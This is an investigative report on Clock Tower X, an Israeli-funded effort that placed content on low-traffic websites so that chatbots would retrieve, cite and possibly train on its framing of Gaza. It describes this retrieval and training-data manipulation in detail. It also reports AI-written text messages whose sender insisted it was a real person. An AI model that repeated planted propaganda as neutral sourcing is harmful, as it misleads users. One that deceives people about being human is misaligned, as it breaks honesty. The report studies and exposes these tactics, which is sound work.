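# How the Israeli-funded Clock Tower X campaign aimed to steer chatbot answers on Gaza

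## What the campaign is and how a web page can reach a chatbot's answer

The Clock Tower X campaign is an Israeli government effort to shape what AI chatbots tell Americans about Israel and its wars. For Drop Site News' investigation *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (28 July 2026), reporters asked Perplexity, a search engine that replies in prose, whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. According to Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), Perplexity replied with one word, "Yes", and its top source was a website that an American firm had built for the Israeli government.

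That website, allyvia.org, publishes articles on what Americans gain from the alliance with Israel. It is one of nine to eleven sites, by reporters' counts, that the firm, Clock Tower X, runs on Israel's behalf. Most of the sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month, and Drop Site News concluded that they were meant mainly for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

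Clock Tower X LLC is a consultancy in Medina, Ohio, owned by Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016 and managed his 2020 campaign. In September 2025 it registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the US law that requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register and label their material. Its direct client is Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt branch of the French advertising group Havas. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), Havas Media Germany is the main contractor for a set of Israeli government campaigns in the United States. Responsible Statecraft, a US foreign policy magazine, reported that Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hired Havas through the state's own advertising agency.

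The contract is reportedly worth $46.5 million, which covers online advertising and a large text-message campaign as well as the websites.

### Two routes from a page to an answer

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a program that produces likely continuations of text. To build one, developers collect an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and have the program repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have scored a little higher. When this process ends, only those numbers remain. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it doesn't store the pages or a record of which page a claim came from. Developers then train it further on examples of good and bad answers, so that it responds to questions and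 declines certain requests. The text the model learned from before anyone used it is called its training data. Developers stop collecting that text on some date, usually months before the public can use the model.

A model that had only its training data would have no information about last week's news and would fill gaps with confident errors. Companies therefore connect their chatbots to web search, a method called retrieval. In outline, the system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, gathers candidate pages, picks a few and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then writes its answer, and the software adds links to some of the pages. A search on the merits of military cooperation could plausibly turn up an article like Allyvia's "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel". A page that goes online on Monday can affect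 an answer on Tuesday, but its effect stops if it drops out of the search results, because the model itself never changed.

The other route, through training, is slower and much less certain. Automated programs called crawlers save copies of web pages. AI companies run their own crawlers and also draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit public archive of the web that adds a new batch of pages about once a month. Developers filter out duplicates, spam and other unwanted material, mix the rest with text from other sources, and train a new model on the result. A page that makes it through all these steps is still one document among a vast number. Common Crawl is nonetheless a sensible place to look for a first trace. Stefan Baack, a former Mozilla researcher quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, thinks that today's generative AI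 "would probably not be possible without Common Crawl". Finding a page there shows that it was available to developers, but it is harder to establish whether any particular model learned from it.

Coverage of the campaign often confuses retrieval with training, partly because headlines use the word "train". In an August 2026 article about a related website, CTech, an Israeli technology news site, wrote that a larger and more visible set of sources can change what a chatbot retrieves or cites, which is different from retraining the model. Perplexity listed Allyvia as a source for its "Yes", so that answer is evidence about retrieval, not about whether Allyvia's articles have entered anyone's training data.

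### The three aims and what a user can see of each

*124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes a second Israeli-funded project as producing material for AI systems to discover, cite and potentially absorb. Each aim builds on the one before it, and the same order fits the Clock Tower sites.

A chatbot must first retrieve a page before it can use it in an answer. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, a search-modelling company that worked on the sites, called it a misconception that anyone can persuade an AI system directly. He described the job as "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". Users may not see this stage, since a chatbot can fetch a dozen pages and link to only three, and the other nine may still have affected the wording.

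The next aim is citation, a link or source name beside the answer. The user can see the source's name but perhaps not the most important fact, a government's involvement, because a name like "allyvia.org" gives no hint of it. According to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, someone using ChatGPT or Claude would have to ask the chatbot for its sources, click through to the site, and scroll to the bottom of the page to find the legally required label identifying the sponsor.

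Finally, a page's content can be absorbed into training data. A later model may then repeat a claim or a framing from the page without a link, even after the website has gone offline. *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (Correio do Brasil, 2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site investigation, says that influence through training is almost impossible for readers to notice, whereas they can at least trace the sources of a live search.

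The evidence for these aims is uneven. The contract promises websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", but doesn't define the phrase. "GPT" is the family of models behind ChatGPT, though people also use it loosely for chatbots in general. In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale confirmed that the sites were meant to affect search engines and chatbots, and defended "ensuring that accurate information is represented in search and AI systems" as ethical. His statement supports retrieval as an aim, and citation follows closely from it. Absorption is the least well documented aim. Responsible Statecraft read the contract's phrase as a plan to reach models through their training data, while Stouffer's account describes only retrieval. Axios wrote of content that AI platforms would "ingest", which could mean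 either.

### How the campaign became public

Nearly all of this came to light through filings that Clock Tower X had to make under FARA, and through reporters who read them.

- August and September 2025: Clock Tower X drafted its contract on 27 August, signed it with Havas on 8 September and registered with the Justice Department on 18 September. This is probably why some reports date the hiring to August and others to September.
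- Late September 2025: Responsible Statecraft published the first report on the contract and its "GPT framing" clause. The sites began posting articles in October.
- February 2026: The same magazine linked Parscale's firm to text messages from "Friends for Peace", Responsible Statecraft having found no sign that such an organization exists.
- March 2026: The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran on 28 February, and the sites turned to the war within days. The Washington Examiner counted 11 sites and obtained Parscale's confirmation of the aim, but could not get ChatGPT, Gemini (Google's chatbot) or Claude to cite any of them.
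- 3 April 2026: Shaw (2026), in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, described the war articles, among them pieces asserting that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes.
- 25 April 2026: Axios explained how the team had designed the sites. Parscale's people told the outlet that chatbots were picking up the material, and declined to provide data. Axios ran a ChatGPT search of its own, using language from one of the sites, and got no citation of any of them.
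- 28 May 2026: The Intercept reported that $13 million of the Israeli money had gone on to Republican digital firms and allies of Parscale.
- Mid-July 2026: Time magazine described the effort to hold on to young conservatives, in a report that Ynet, an Israeli news site, summarized. Days later the Wall Street Journal valued the contract at more than $45 million and found, by Ynet's account, that chatbots had at times shared links to Allyvia.
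- 28 July 2026: Drop Site News published its tests of several chatbots and its search of training data.
- August 2026: Politico reported on the Hanover Institute, a supposed think tank that another contractor, Piro Inc., runs with Israeli money. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* and a Guardian investigation followed.
- 22 September 2026: Thakker (2026), in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda*, reported yet another website of this type.

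The campaign may have become more effective between the spring and the summer, but the results listed here can't show that because the reporters asked different questions of different products. The spring tests covered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whereas the citations that Drop Site obtained in July came from Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, which neither earlier outlet reported testing.

The July reports also set off a political dispute in Washington. On Joe Rogan's podcast, Vice President JD Vance spoke of a well-funded campaign to derail the negotiations with Iran and pointed to the Time article. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that claims of attacks on the deal or the administration were false (*Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*). The dispute is mostly about paid influencers rather than the websites.

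### Why Israel wanted it

In its June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) described its task as helping Havas with a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism". According to Ynet, a Foreign Ministry official told Time that the campaign was also meant to keep young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. Parscale acknowledged that goal. Common Dreams, quoting the same Time report, wrote that the official also said Parscale had won the job by offering a command of both the modern internet and the movement that Trump had built.

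Americans' views of Israel have become much more negative since 2022. Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* draws on a survey of 3,507 US adults in late March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran. Sixty percent had an unfavorable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier and 42% in 2022. The share with a very unfavorable view rose from 10% in 2022 to 28%. Among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, 80% had an unfavorable view. For a firm with Parscale's contacts, the figure that mattered was probably the 57% of Republicans under 50 who viewed Israel unfavorably, up from 50% in 2025. Older Republicans remained largely positive.

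These numbers measure opinion of the country. In May, Pew asked 12,574 adults about the Israeli people, and 52% were favorable and 42% unfavorable, according to JTA's *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown more negative, survey finds* (2026). Americans view Israel's government much less favorably, the article reported. That gap matters for any publicity campaign because it suggests that a good part of the hostility concerns what the state does.

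The campaign included chatbots because Parscale thought they were worsening negative sentiment toward Israel. Axios reported his view that AI platforms were drawing mostly on anti-Israel information and passing that sentiment on. Israel's allies also say the country has to answer influence campaigns by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement, according to Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal report.

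Israel raised its budget for public diplomacy (*hasbara* in Hebrew) from $150 million in 2025 to about $730 million for 2026. Even the 2025 sum was about 20 times what the country had spent before the Gaza war, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million*. In shekels, the budget grew by a factor of 4.3, from 545 million to 2.35 billion, by the figures in The New Arab's *Israel to quadruple hasbara spend in bid to salvage international reputation* (2025). The increase is larger in dollars because the shekel strengthened. When the 2025 increase passed, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar explained the reasoning in a statement quoted in The Times of Israel's *Massive public diplomacy budget boost approved for Foreign Ministry*: "Public opinion in democratic countries influences elected officials." Later that year, he compared such spending to buying jets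 and missile interceptors.

Scholars of public diplomacy whom The Times of Israel consulted were overwhelmingly doubtful that the campaign would work. Shibley Telhami of the University of Maryland, who served on a US advisory commission when Washington tried to repair its image after the invasion of Iraq, expects messaging to change opinion only slightly, because people judge the policies themselves. Ilan Manor of Ben-Gurion University thinks people have stopped believing the Israeli state, so the quality of its message hardly matters. Neither was talking specifically about chatbots. But if Manor is right, chatbots are attractive because their answers appear to come from a neutral assistant, and users would have to at least click on a source and scroll down to see the state's name.

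## The contract and where the money went

Chatbots were a small part of the work Havas bought from Clock Tower X. The first contract was for a broad advertising campaign aimed at young Americans, and only one of its clauses mentioned AI. Most of the spending that reporters have traced went to text messages, advertising and consulting.

### The first contract

The contract with Havas lists the State of Israel as the supervising entity, according to YAC News. Responsible Statecraft identified the firm's contact in the Israeli government as Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry. On LinkedIn, Shayovich describes leading a public diplomacy campaign called "project 545". The name probably comes from the 545 million shekels that Israel budgeted for such work in 2025.

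The signing date of 8 September 2025 comes from YAC News, a small outlet that used Claude to research and draft its article, so a second source would be useful. But the date fits the registration deadline under FARA, which gives an agent ten days to register after taking on the work. Clock Tower X registered exactly ten days after 8 September. If the August draft had been the binding agreement, the firm would have registered late.

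Havas already had a $600,000 contract for this kind of work with SKDK, an American public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. SKDK ended its registration two days after Clock Tower X drafted its agreement. In mid-September the news site Sludge reported that SKDK had planned to use automated accounts to spread pro-Israel content, and SKDK denied carrying out the plan. Clock Tower X, its successor, had a contract ten times as large. Shaw (2025), in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, put it at $6 million, with Havas paying $1.5 million a month for four months, until 31 December. Clock Tower X also promised to add matching funds, but later reports on its finances don't mention whether it did.

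For this money, the firm agreed to provide:

- at least 100 original pieces a month (videos, graphics, audio and text), which the contract calls "root creative assets", and 5,000 variants of them, or about 50 versions of each piece;
- content of which at least 80% would suit Gen Z, roughly people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts;
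- at least 50 million paid impressions a month, an impression being one display of an advertisement to one person;
- a report within 30 days on the culture, demographics and opinions of the audience;
- "monthly search engine optimization campaigns", meaning work to move chosen pages up the results of Google and Bing, with software from Market Brew;
- "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations";
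- the "integration of narrative messaging" into the properties of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster.

The impressions were cheap, even though they sound like the most demanding item. Shaw reported that the average price had to stay below $2 per thousand, so 50 million of them would cost less than $100,000, about a fifteenth of Havas's monthly payment. Paid impressions also don't mean that anyone sought out the material. When Poulson checked the campaign's YouTube channel, Allies for Peace, for *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, its most popular video had about 8,900 views. A video on Allyvia's homepage had 364.

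Havas was to judge Clock Tower X's performance by "sentiment movement" among the people its content reached, according to the Washington Examiner. An advertiser can try to measure this by surveying people before and after they see a video. Measuring it for the GPT clause seems much harder, because the people affected would be users of someone else's chatbot, and neither Havas nor Clock Tower X could know who they were or what they had asked. The contract sets monthly targets for videos and impressions, but the reports on it mention no target for chatbot answers, so Clock Tower X could have met every published target without changing any chatbot's answers.

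### How $6 million became $46.5 million

Clock Tower X disclosed an extension on 26 December 2025, and reporters have read it in two ways. Poulson took it as raising the contract's total value by $3 million, from $6 million to $9 million, and Shaw described it the same way in April 2026. On the other reading, the extension added $9 million to the original $6 million.

The second reading, that December added $9 million, is very likely correct. The Washington Examiner described the most recent contract, as of March, as a $6 million lump sum plus $3 million for an "advertising budget". Havas had been paying the original $6 million in monthly instalments, so a lump sum of the same size looks like new money. The firm's receipts also support this reading. The Intercept found in a filing from May that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas, which fits the first contract plus a separate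 $9 million. That figure is hard to reach if December added only $3 million. The firm would then have had $9 million by the end of March, and the monthly payments that started in April were $4.5 million each, so one would have brought the total to $13.5 million and two to $18 million.

In late April, however, Axios reported that Israel had paid the firm $9 million, which fits the lower figure. Axios may have counted only the December agreement, or interpreted it as Poulson and Shaw did.

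The largest sum is in a new agreement with Havas, dated 2 June, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 7 June. It schedules seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026, for a total of $31.5 million. Each payment is described only as "Digital Advertising".

| Agreement | Months covered | Amount | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | September to December 2025 | $6 million | $1.5 million |
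| December 2025 | probably January to March 2026 | $9 million | $3 million |
| June 2026 | April to October 2026 | $31.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Total | | $46.5 million | |

The total matches the figure Drop Site News published in July and is consistent with the "more than $45 million" that Ynet attributed to the Wall Street Journal. If December had added only $3 million, the total would be $40.5 million, which fits neither report.

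The months for the December agreement are inferred from the gap between the other two agreements. If the inference is right, Havas raised the monthly rate by $1.5 million each time. That would also explain why Time magazine's figure of about $1.5 million a month, which Ynet repeated in July, is so much lower than the others. Time's figure was the rate in the first contract, and by July the scheduled payments were three times as high.

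The June schedule starts two months before the date of the agreement. Axios had reported in April that Israel "recently re-upped its contract", so Havas and Clock Tower X may have settled the new terms in the spring and written them down later. A schedule shows only what Havas agreed to pay. Of the $46.5 million, only about the first $15 million appears in a public account of money that Clock Tower X had received.

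Even the smaller amount is unusually large. According to Ynet's summary, the Journal found that other Trump advisers working for foreign governments, including Saudi Arabia, India and Qatar, typically received tens of thousands of dollars a month. The comparison is a little unfair to Parscale, because those advisers were lobbyists selling their own time and contacts, while Clock Tower X passes most of its money on to other companies.

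### Who received the money

Foreign agents have to account periodically for what they receive and spend. The U.S. Department of Justice lists a statement of this kind from Clock Tower X on 18 May 2026, which is probably the document that The Intercept reported on ten days later. Clock Tower X had passed about $13 million of its $15 million to other firms:

- SparkFire Technologies, an AI chatbot company that runs the text messages, received about $6 million. The Journal's figure, for payments up to mid-May, was $6.5 million.
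- Portman Road Strategies, which belongs to the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising.
- Salem Media Representatives, a subsidiary of Salem Media, received over $500,000 for advertisements.
- Three Tech, a software developer with links to several of Parscale's companies, received close to $500,000.

These four recipients account for about $12 million. The others include Parscale's AI company Eyesover, which shares Clock Tower X's address in Medina.

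Many of the people and companies involved had worked together for years. Shields and Parscale recommended each other's services to Republican campaigns during Trump's first term, according to The Intercept, and 14 of the 18 people on the Clock Tower X team work for another of Shields's firms, Convergence Media. In late 2024, almost a year before the contract, Parscale flew to Israel and told officials that the companies he had built and invested in were together "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews, according to Ynet. Given these ties, it isn't surprising that much of the money stayed within this group. But that makes the filings harder to interpret, because a payment from one of these firms to another shows little about what Israel got for it.

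The text messages are the best documented of these purchases. Since November 2025, Americans have been getting texts from unknown numbers in the name of "Friends for Peace" or "Partners in Peace". The sender goes by Emma, Sarah or John and asks, for example, how talks with Iran will affect global security. The Journal found that AI writes the messages. SparkFire's system analyses each conversation, stores the data and uses it to aim further messages at the same person, often with links to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. In one exchange, which Responsible Statecraft reported and Khan (2026) reposted, "John" warned that much of the content from Gaza was fake and sent an Allies for Peace video claiming that bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings there were "all fabricated content". Beth Surdut, an artist who received a text in June, noticed that her correspondent kept rephrasing what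 she wrote. When she said she didn't think it was a real person, it tried to convince her that it was. SparkFire told the Journal that human staff take part throughout. The company also advertises a "conversion rate" of 45%, though this seems to be a general marketing claim, not a result from the Israeli campaign. Parscale has said that one goal is to find out what worries people most about Israel and report their responses to the Israeli government.

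The payment to Salem Media was much smaller, but it has drawn more criticism because Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer. Salem owns a national radio network and conservative websites such as PJ Media and RedState. The first contract committed Parscale's consultancy to placing Israel's messages with a company he helps to run. Salem's vice president for communications, who also works for Parscale's digital strategy company, registered as a foreign agent for Israel in October 2025. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the country's second-largest conservative talk network.

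Salem and Parscale replied that they don't pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel, and that the money bought online advertising. The filing partly supports them, since the only payment to Salem that The Intercept found was for ads. But "narrative messaging" could cover much more than ads, and an executive can influence a company without paying it. Listening to the shows wouldn't settle the matter either, because many of Salem's hosts supported Israel long before the contract and would probably have aired favorable segments without it.

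### What the chatbot work may have cost

Of the first $15 million, about $11 million went to SparkFire and Portman Road, and another $500,000 went to ads with Salem. That left roughly $3.5 million for everything else, including software, videos, search optimization, the websites, and Clock Tower X's own staff and profit. These payments rule out the claim in some coverage that influencing chatbots cost $46.5 million. Democracy Now!, for example, reported that Israel had awarded that sum for a project that "involves creating websites and blog posts about Israel".

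The chatbot work probably cost far less than this remainder. The sites had published hundreds of articles by July, and it doesn't take millions of dollars to write and host that many. The work could also have cost somewhat more than the remainder, because the categories overlap. The Washington Examiner reported that Convergence Media staff helped set up the websites, and some of the consulting fees paid to Portman Road, Shields's other firm, may have covered their time. The texting campaign also sends people to the websites.

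It is less clear what the $31.5 million in the June schedule was for. The label "Digital Advertising" suggests that most of it was for ads, but the label may be loose. Elsewhere in the same filing, Clock Tower X described the arrangement as a "monthly fee for services" and its activities as "consistent with the registration", which would cover everything it was already doing. The text messages and website publishing continued in June, but the schedule has no separate line for either.

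Payments to Market Brew would be the most informative, since its work was on search engines and AI systems. The first contract provided for the use of its software, but the company isn't among the recipients The Intercept named. According to Axios, Parscale's firm invests in Market Brew, so Market Brew may have worked for a small fee or received its money through one of Parscale's other businesses.

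The $46.5 million also does not include Israel's agreements with other American firms, such as Piro's contract for the Hanover Institute. Ynet counted at least six companies that Israel hired in a year for publicity work in the United States. One of them, Show Faith by Works, planned to spend more than $3 million to reach churchgoers and Christian students, partly through ads sent to phones in and around churches. Its founder later told the Journal that most of the budget had gone to a mobile museum instead.

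### After October 2026

The last payment in the June schedule was for October 2026, and it is unclear whether Havas has renewed the contract since then. The campaign showed no sign of winding down over the summer. Five more people registered in July to work for Clock Tower X, three of them on the last day of the month, according to the Justice Department's list. The firm was also filing copies of new campaign material about every two days.

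Israel hired another firm as the schedule was running out. Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, reported that Starboard, a digital marketing company in Virginia, signed a $500,000 contract on 13 October. Starboard says it has a database of more than 25 million verified conservatives. The work is to last 120 days and includes polling on whether the content changes people's views. Starboard must also report a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", apparently the price of changing one person's mind about Israel. The contract came through LDRS Group, an influencer marketing firm in Tel Aviv, not Havas, so Starboard may be working alongside Clock Tower X rather than replacing it.

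## The websites and the questions they were written to answer

Part of Havas's money paid for a set of websites with invented names, each with its own slogan and apparent purpose. They cover most of what an American might ask a chatbot about Israel, including how many civilians have died in Gaza, whether there was a famine, whether the killing amounts to genocide, and what the United States gets out of the alliance. FARA requires Clock Tower X to file copies of what it distributes, so the articles will remain readable in the Justice Department's database even if the sites go offline.

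### The eleven sites

The Washington Examiner listed eleven sites in March 2026. The headlines and slogans below come from the firm's filings and from Poulson, who reviewed the early ones.

| Site | How it presents itself | Subject | Sample headline, heading or slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyvia | Organization promoting the alliance | What Americans gain from Israel | "Why Israel's Integration Into CENTCOM Reshaped Regional Security" |
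| Paxpoint | Blog on peace and coexistence | Arab-Israeli agreements, Hamas, the Palestinian Authority | "Promised Reform, Old Practice" |
| Fact Signal | Fact-checking site and "Global Intelligence Hub" | Criticism of Israel's conduct in Gaza | "Examining the Controversy of Gaza's Civilian Death Toll" |
| Justorium | Legal site | International law, courts, self-defense | "Israel Had No Choice" |
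| Econora | Site on economic partnership | Trade | "Building Prosperity Through US and Israel Economic Partnership" |
| Innovascope | Site on innovation | Israeli technology and medicine | "From startups to medical breakthroughs" |
| Culturavia | Site on cultural and religious ties | Christianity, shared values, sport | "Christianity in Israel: The Facts" |
| Compassion Pulse | Humanitarian site | Aid and the human cost of war | "Keeping Aid Moving Under Fire" |
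| Cognitura | "Research & Education Platform" | How radical groups recruit | "The American Reinvention of a Palestinian Terrorist Organization" |
| Feeding You Fiction | Fact-checking site with a skull in its logo | Rebuttals of Israel's critics | Mainly videos |
| Truth About Iran | Information page | Criticism of Iran's government | "This is how we keep America safe" (from an email) |

Reporters' counts differ partly because the campaign grew. Poulson, writing around January 2026, found nine brands, including Allies for Peace, a video channel with no articles. The list omitted Cognitura, Truth About Iran and Compassion Pulse, although Clock Tower X (2025) had already filed a Compassion Pulse article on 29 December. The Examiner counted only websites and included Truth About Iran, which was new in March. Drop Site counted ten in July. Clock Tower X (2026) filed Fact Signal pages that month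 with a footer that links to eight sister sites but omits Feeding You Fiction and Truth About Iran. Adding Allies for Peace to the Examiner's list makes twelve brands.

Drop Site's traffic figures showed that few people visit the sites, and their social media pages also have few followers. Justorium's Facebook page had three followers when Clock Tower X (2026) filed a copy of it on 3 July. A month earlier, when Clock Tower X (2026) filed the Allies for Peace channel page, the channel had 739 subscribers and 57 videos. One recent clip had about 10,000 views while three others had 16, 42 and 108, so the popular one was probably advertised.

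Parscale has confirmed that chatbots were a target, and many of the page titles resemble what someone would type into one. Paxpoint has pages on whether Israel wants to occupy Gaza and whether its forces target civilians, and Fact Signal has one on whether there was a famine. The sites' low traffic doesn't prove that the firm wrote for machines, since many advocacy sites have few readers.

### The conduct of the war in Gaza

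In "The Reality Behind Gaza's 'Journalists': Terror Ties, Propaganda, and the Laws of War", Clock Tower X claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations, according to Drop Site News. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, makes a weaker claim, and only about journalists who were killed. Its *Who are the killed Gazan journalists affiliated with Palestinian terror groups* relies on an Israeli research center and says "a substantial number" of them had such ties, which could mean well under half.

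Much depends on what counts as a link. In JNS's *Fake news*, the commentator Gilboa argues that almost all journalists in Gaza work for Hamas media, for Al Jazeera or for Western outlets that Hamas censors, and that most are propagandists. Under the laws of war, however, a propagandist is still a civilian. An army may target a reporter who takes a direct part in the fighting, but not one who only draws a salary from a Hamas-run station. Fact Signal has a better argument when it points to notices in which armed groups claimed as members people whom the press had called journalists. Those cases matter, but they don't show that most journalists were members.

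The United Nations has counted 242 journalists killed, a figure that JNS calls inflated. Earlier, Forbidden Stories' *Where International Law Goes to Die* attributed 170 deaths since the start of the war to Israeli fire. It cited a finding by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, that Israel had held nobody accountable. Gaza's reporters have also been accused of staging their footage. In *Gazawood*, Reporters Without Borders calls this a smear campaign and notes that influential pro-Israel accounts spread it. Allies for Peace also suggested that footage was staged, in a video asking viewers whether the Gaza updates in their feeds were real.

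Another article casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom, by Drop Site's account, the Israeli military killed in 2024. Skeptics have made a narrower case elsewhere. Zlochin's *The shape-shifting story of Hind Rajab* accepts that she died in Gaza City in late January along with six relatives. It disputes the intent, arguing that Al Jazeera, the BBC, the Washington Post and Sky News turned a "fog-of-war tragedy" into a story of deliberate execution. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the killing happened should get a plain yes, which a page of general doubts could easily obscure.

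Other pages are much more careful in tone. A July 2026 Fact Signal article on whether Israel is aiming for permanent control over Gaza concludes that military presence alone doesn't settle the question. It cites Israel's withdrawals from Sinai in 1982 and from Gaza in 2005 as evidence that Israel gives up territory. It acknowledges that "some Israeli officials" favor expanding settlements but names none of them, though Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich has publicly called for settling Gaza. It also summarizes Israel's defense of the blockade as a judgment that protecting Israeli civilians matters more than the "inconveniences" of enforcement.

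### A close reading of the death toll article

On 24 July 2026, Fact Signal published "Examining the Controversy of Gaza's Civilian Death Toll", and Clock Tower X filed it the same day. It is one of the more moderate articles, so it is a fairer test of the sites than the polemics are.

Most of the article's sentences are accurate. Gaza's Health Ministry, which operates under Hamas, had reported 70,125 deaths by 4 December 2025, and it doesn't separate fighters from civilians. The article is also right that destroyed records and bodies under rubble make counting hard, and that a death toll can't by itself prove a war crime. The writer acknowledges that the total may be "a documented minimum" and, remarkably for a website that the Israeli government pays for, estimates that Israeli military action caused about 61,000 deaths, including roughly 36,000 civilians.

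The article is selective mostly in what it counts. It uses a death toll that was almost eight months old, from an analysis it calls "recent". It gives a number for the natural deaths that might lower the total (13,000 to 14,000 over 26 months) but none for the missing people who might raise it. It repeats more than a dozen times, in nearly the same words, that deaths alone don't prove deliberate targeting or a war crime. It never mentions the UN inquiry or the International Court of Justice orders, which address the legal question directly.

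The disputed claim is that about 25,000 of the 61,000 dead, or 41%, were combatants. The article first attributes this to "an analysis of the available casualty data" and later to "a Factsignal analysis", so Clock Tower X is citing itself. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli military intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. The military disputed the reported figures, and a list of names will miss some fighters. The gap is still very large, and Fact Signal's readers don't learn of it.

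The article also presents three figures as if they supported one estimate, but they imply different totals. Going from 70,125 to 61,000 removes about 9,000 deaths. If all the natural deaths were on the ministry's list, removing them would leave between about 56,000 and 57,000. The article also cites a survey in which war injuries caused 75% of deaths, and applying that share to the ministry's total would leave about 53,000.

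The article comes closest to a false statement where the writer says that this survey shows a need for "adjustments to overall totals". Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that published the survey in July 2025, had surveyed its own staff in Gaza and their families. The 75% figure describes deaths in those households, so it can't show how many people on the ministry's list died of natural causes.

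The references are also false. Every link leads to Fact Signal or a sister site, and some lead to pages on other subjects. "Demographic analysis" links to an article about Israeli settlements, and "conflict-death documentation" links to one about Iran. A Fact Signal article on human shields from the same week links Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule at issue, to the website's terms of use. Anyone who clicked would notice at once, but a program given only the text might treat these as ordinary references.

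Cognitura is more careful. Its July article on the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a Marxist armed group, cites a George Washington University study and the US Treasury, along with advocacy groups such as NGO Monitor. The article says the study doesn't accuse mainstream pro-Palestinian organizations of being secretly controlled by the PFLP.

### Genocide and international law

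The sites dispute the charge of genocide in language that ranges from cautious to scathing. The death toll article says that high casualty counts aren't legal proof of genocide, then links to a Fact Signal page whose address calls the charge "the lie that must die". The sites' main arguments are that many of the dead were fighters, that Hamas operates among civilians, and that evacuation notices, humanitarian corridors and aid deliveries count against an intent to destroy Palestinians as a group.

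The argument about intent is the serious one, because the Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Accused of “Genocide” at the International Court of Justice* (2024) explains that South Africa accused Israel of such intent in a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. In January 2024 the court found that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible. It ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts and to enable humanitarian aid. It issued further orders on aid in March and on the Rafah offensive in May. None of the orders decided whether Israel had committed genocide, though people often cite them as if they had.

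A UN Commission of Inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and inferred intent from officials' statements and the pattern of conduct, including the siege and the destruction of health care. Israel rejected the report as distorted and false. The commission is not a court, and its inference about intent is open to challenge. But the commission didn't base its finding on the death toll alone, so Fact Signal's most repeated legal point doesn't rebut the finding.

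According to Factifada's *Key Events*, a pro-Palestinian chronology, Palestine's lawyer Paul Reichler also said that the ICJ's advisory opinion of October 2025 found that Israel's total blockade from March to May 2025 had breached the Fourth Geneva Convention and caused starvation. This is a party's reading of a non-binding opinion, and Israel rejected the opinion too.

On other legal charges, the sites often shift from the charge to the people making it. A July article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed explains fairly enough why NGOs speak of apartheid in the West Bank, where Palestinians live under military law and Israeli settlers don't. It then turns to a South African bill that critics consider a threat to Jewish life, and to the selective use of international law. In August, Clock Tower X (2026) filed social media posts for Allyvia and Justorium. One said that the International Criminal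 Court had "removed its own chief" and that Israel saw the decision as confirming its doubts about the court's credibility. But the court's judges issued the arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, so a prosecutor's removal wouldn't by itself undo them.

Justorium also attacked Wikipedia in an article of 2 January 2026, "How Wikipedia is Being Manipulated to Distort the Record on Israel", which alleged "signs of coordinated bias and manipulation". Poulson read this as an attempt to force changes to Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide. Israel isn't alone in questioning that article's neutrality, as Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales had criticized it two months earlier. Proving coordination, however, would take more than showing that an article is biased. Wikipedia is also an obvious target for anyone trying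 to influence chatbots, because chatbots draw on it heavily in both search and training.

### Famine

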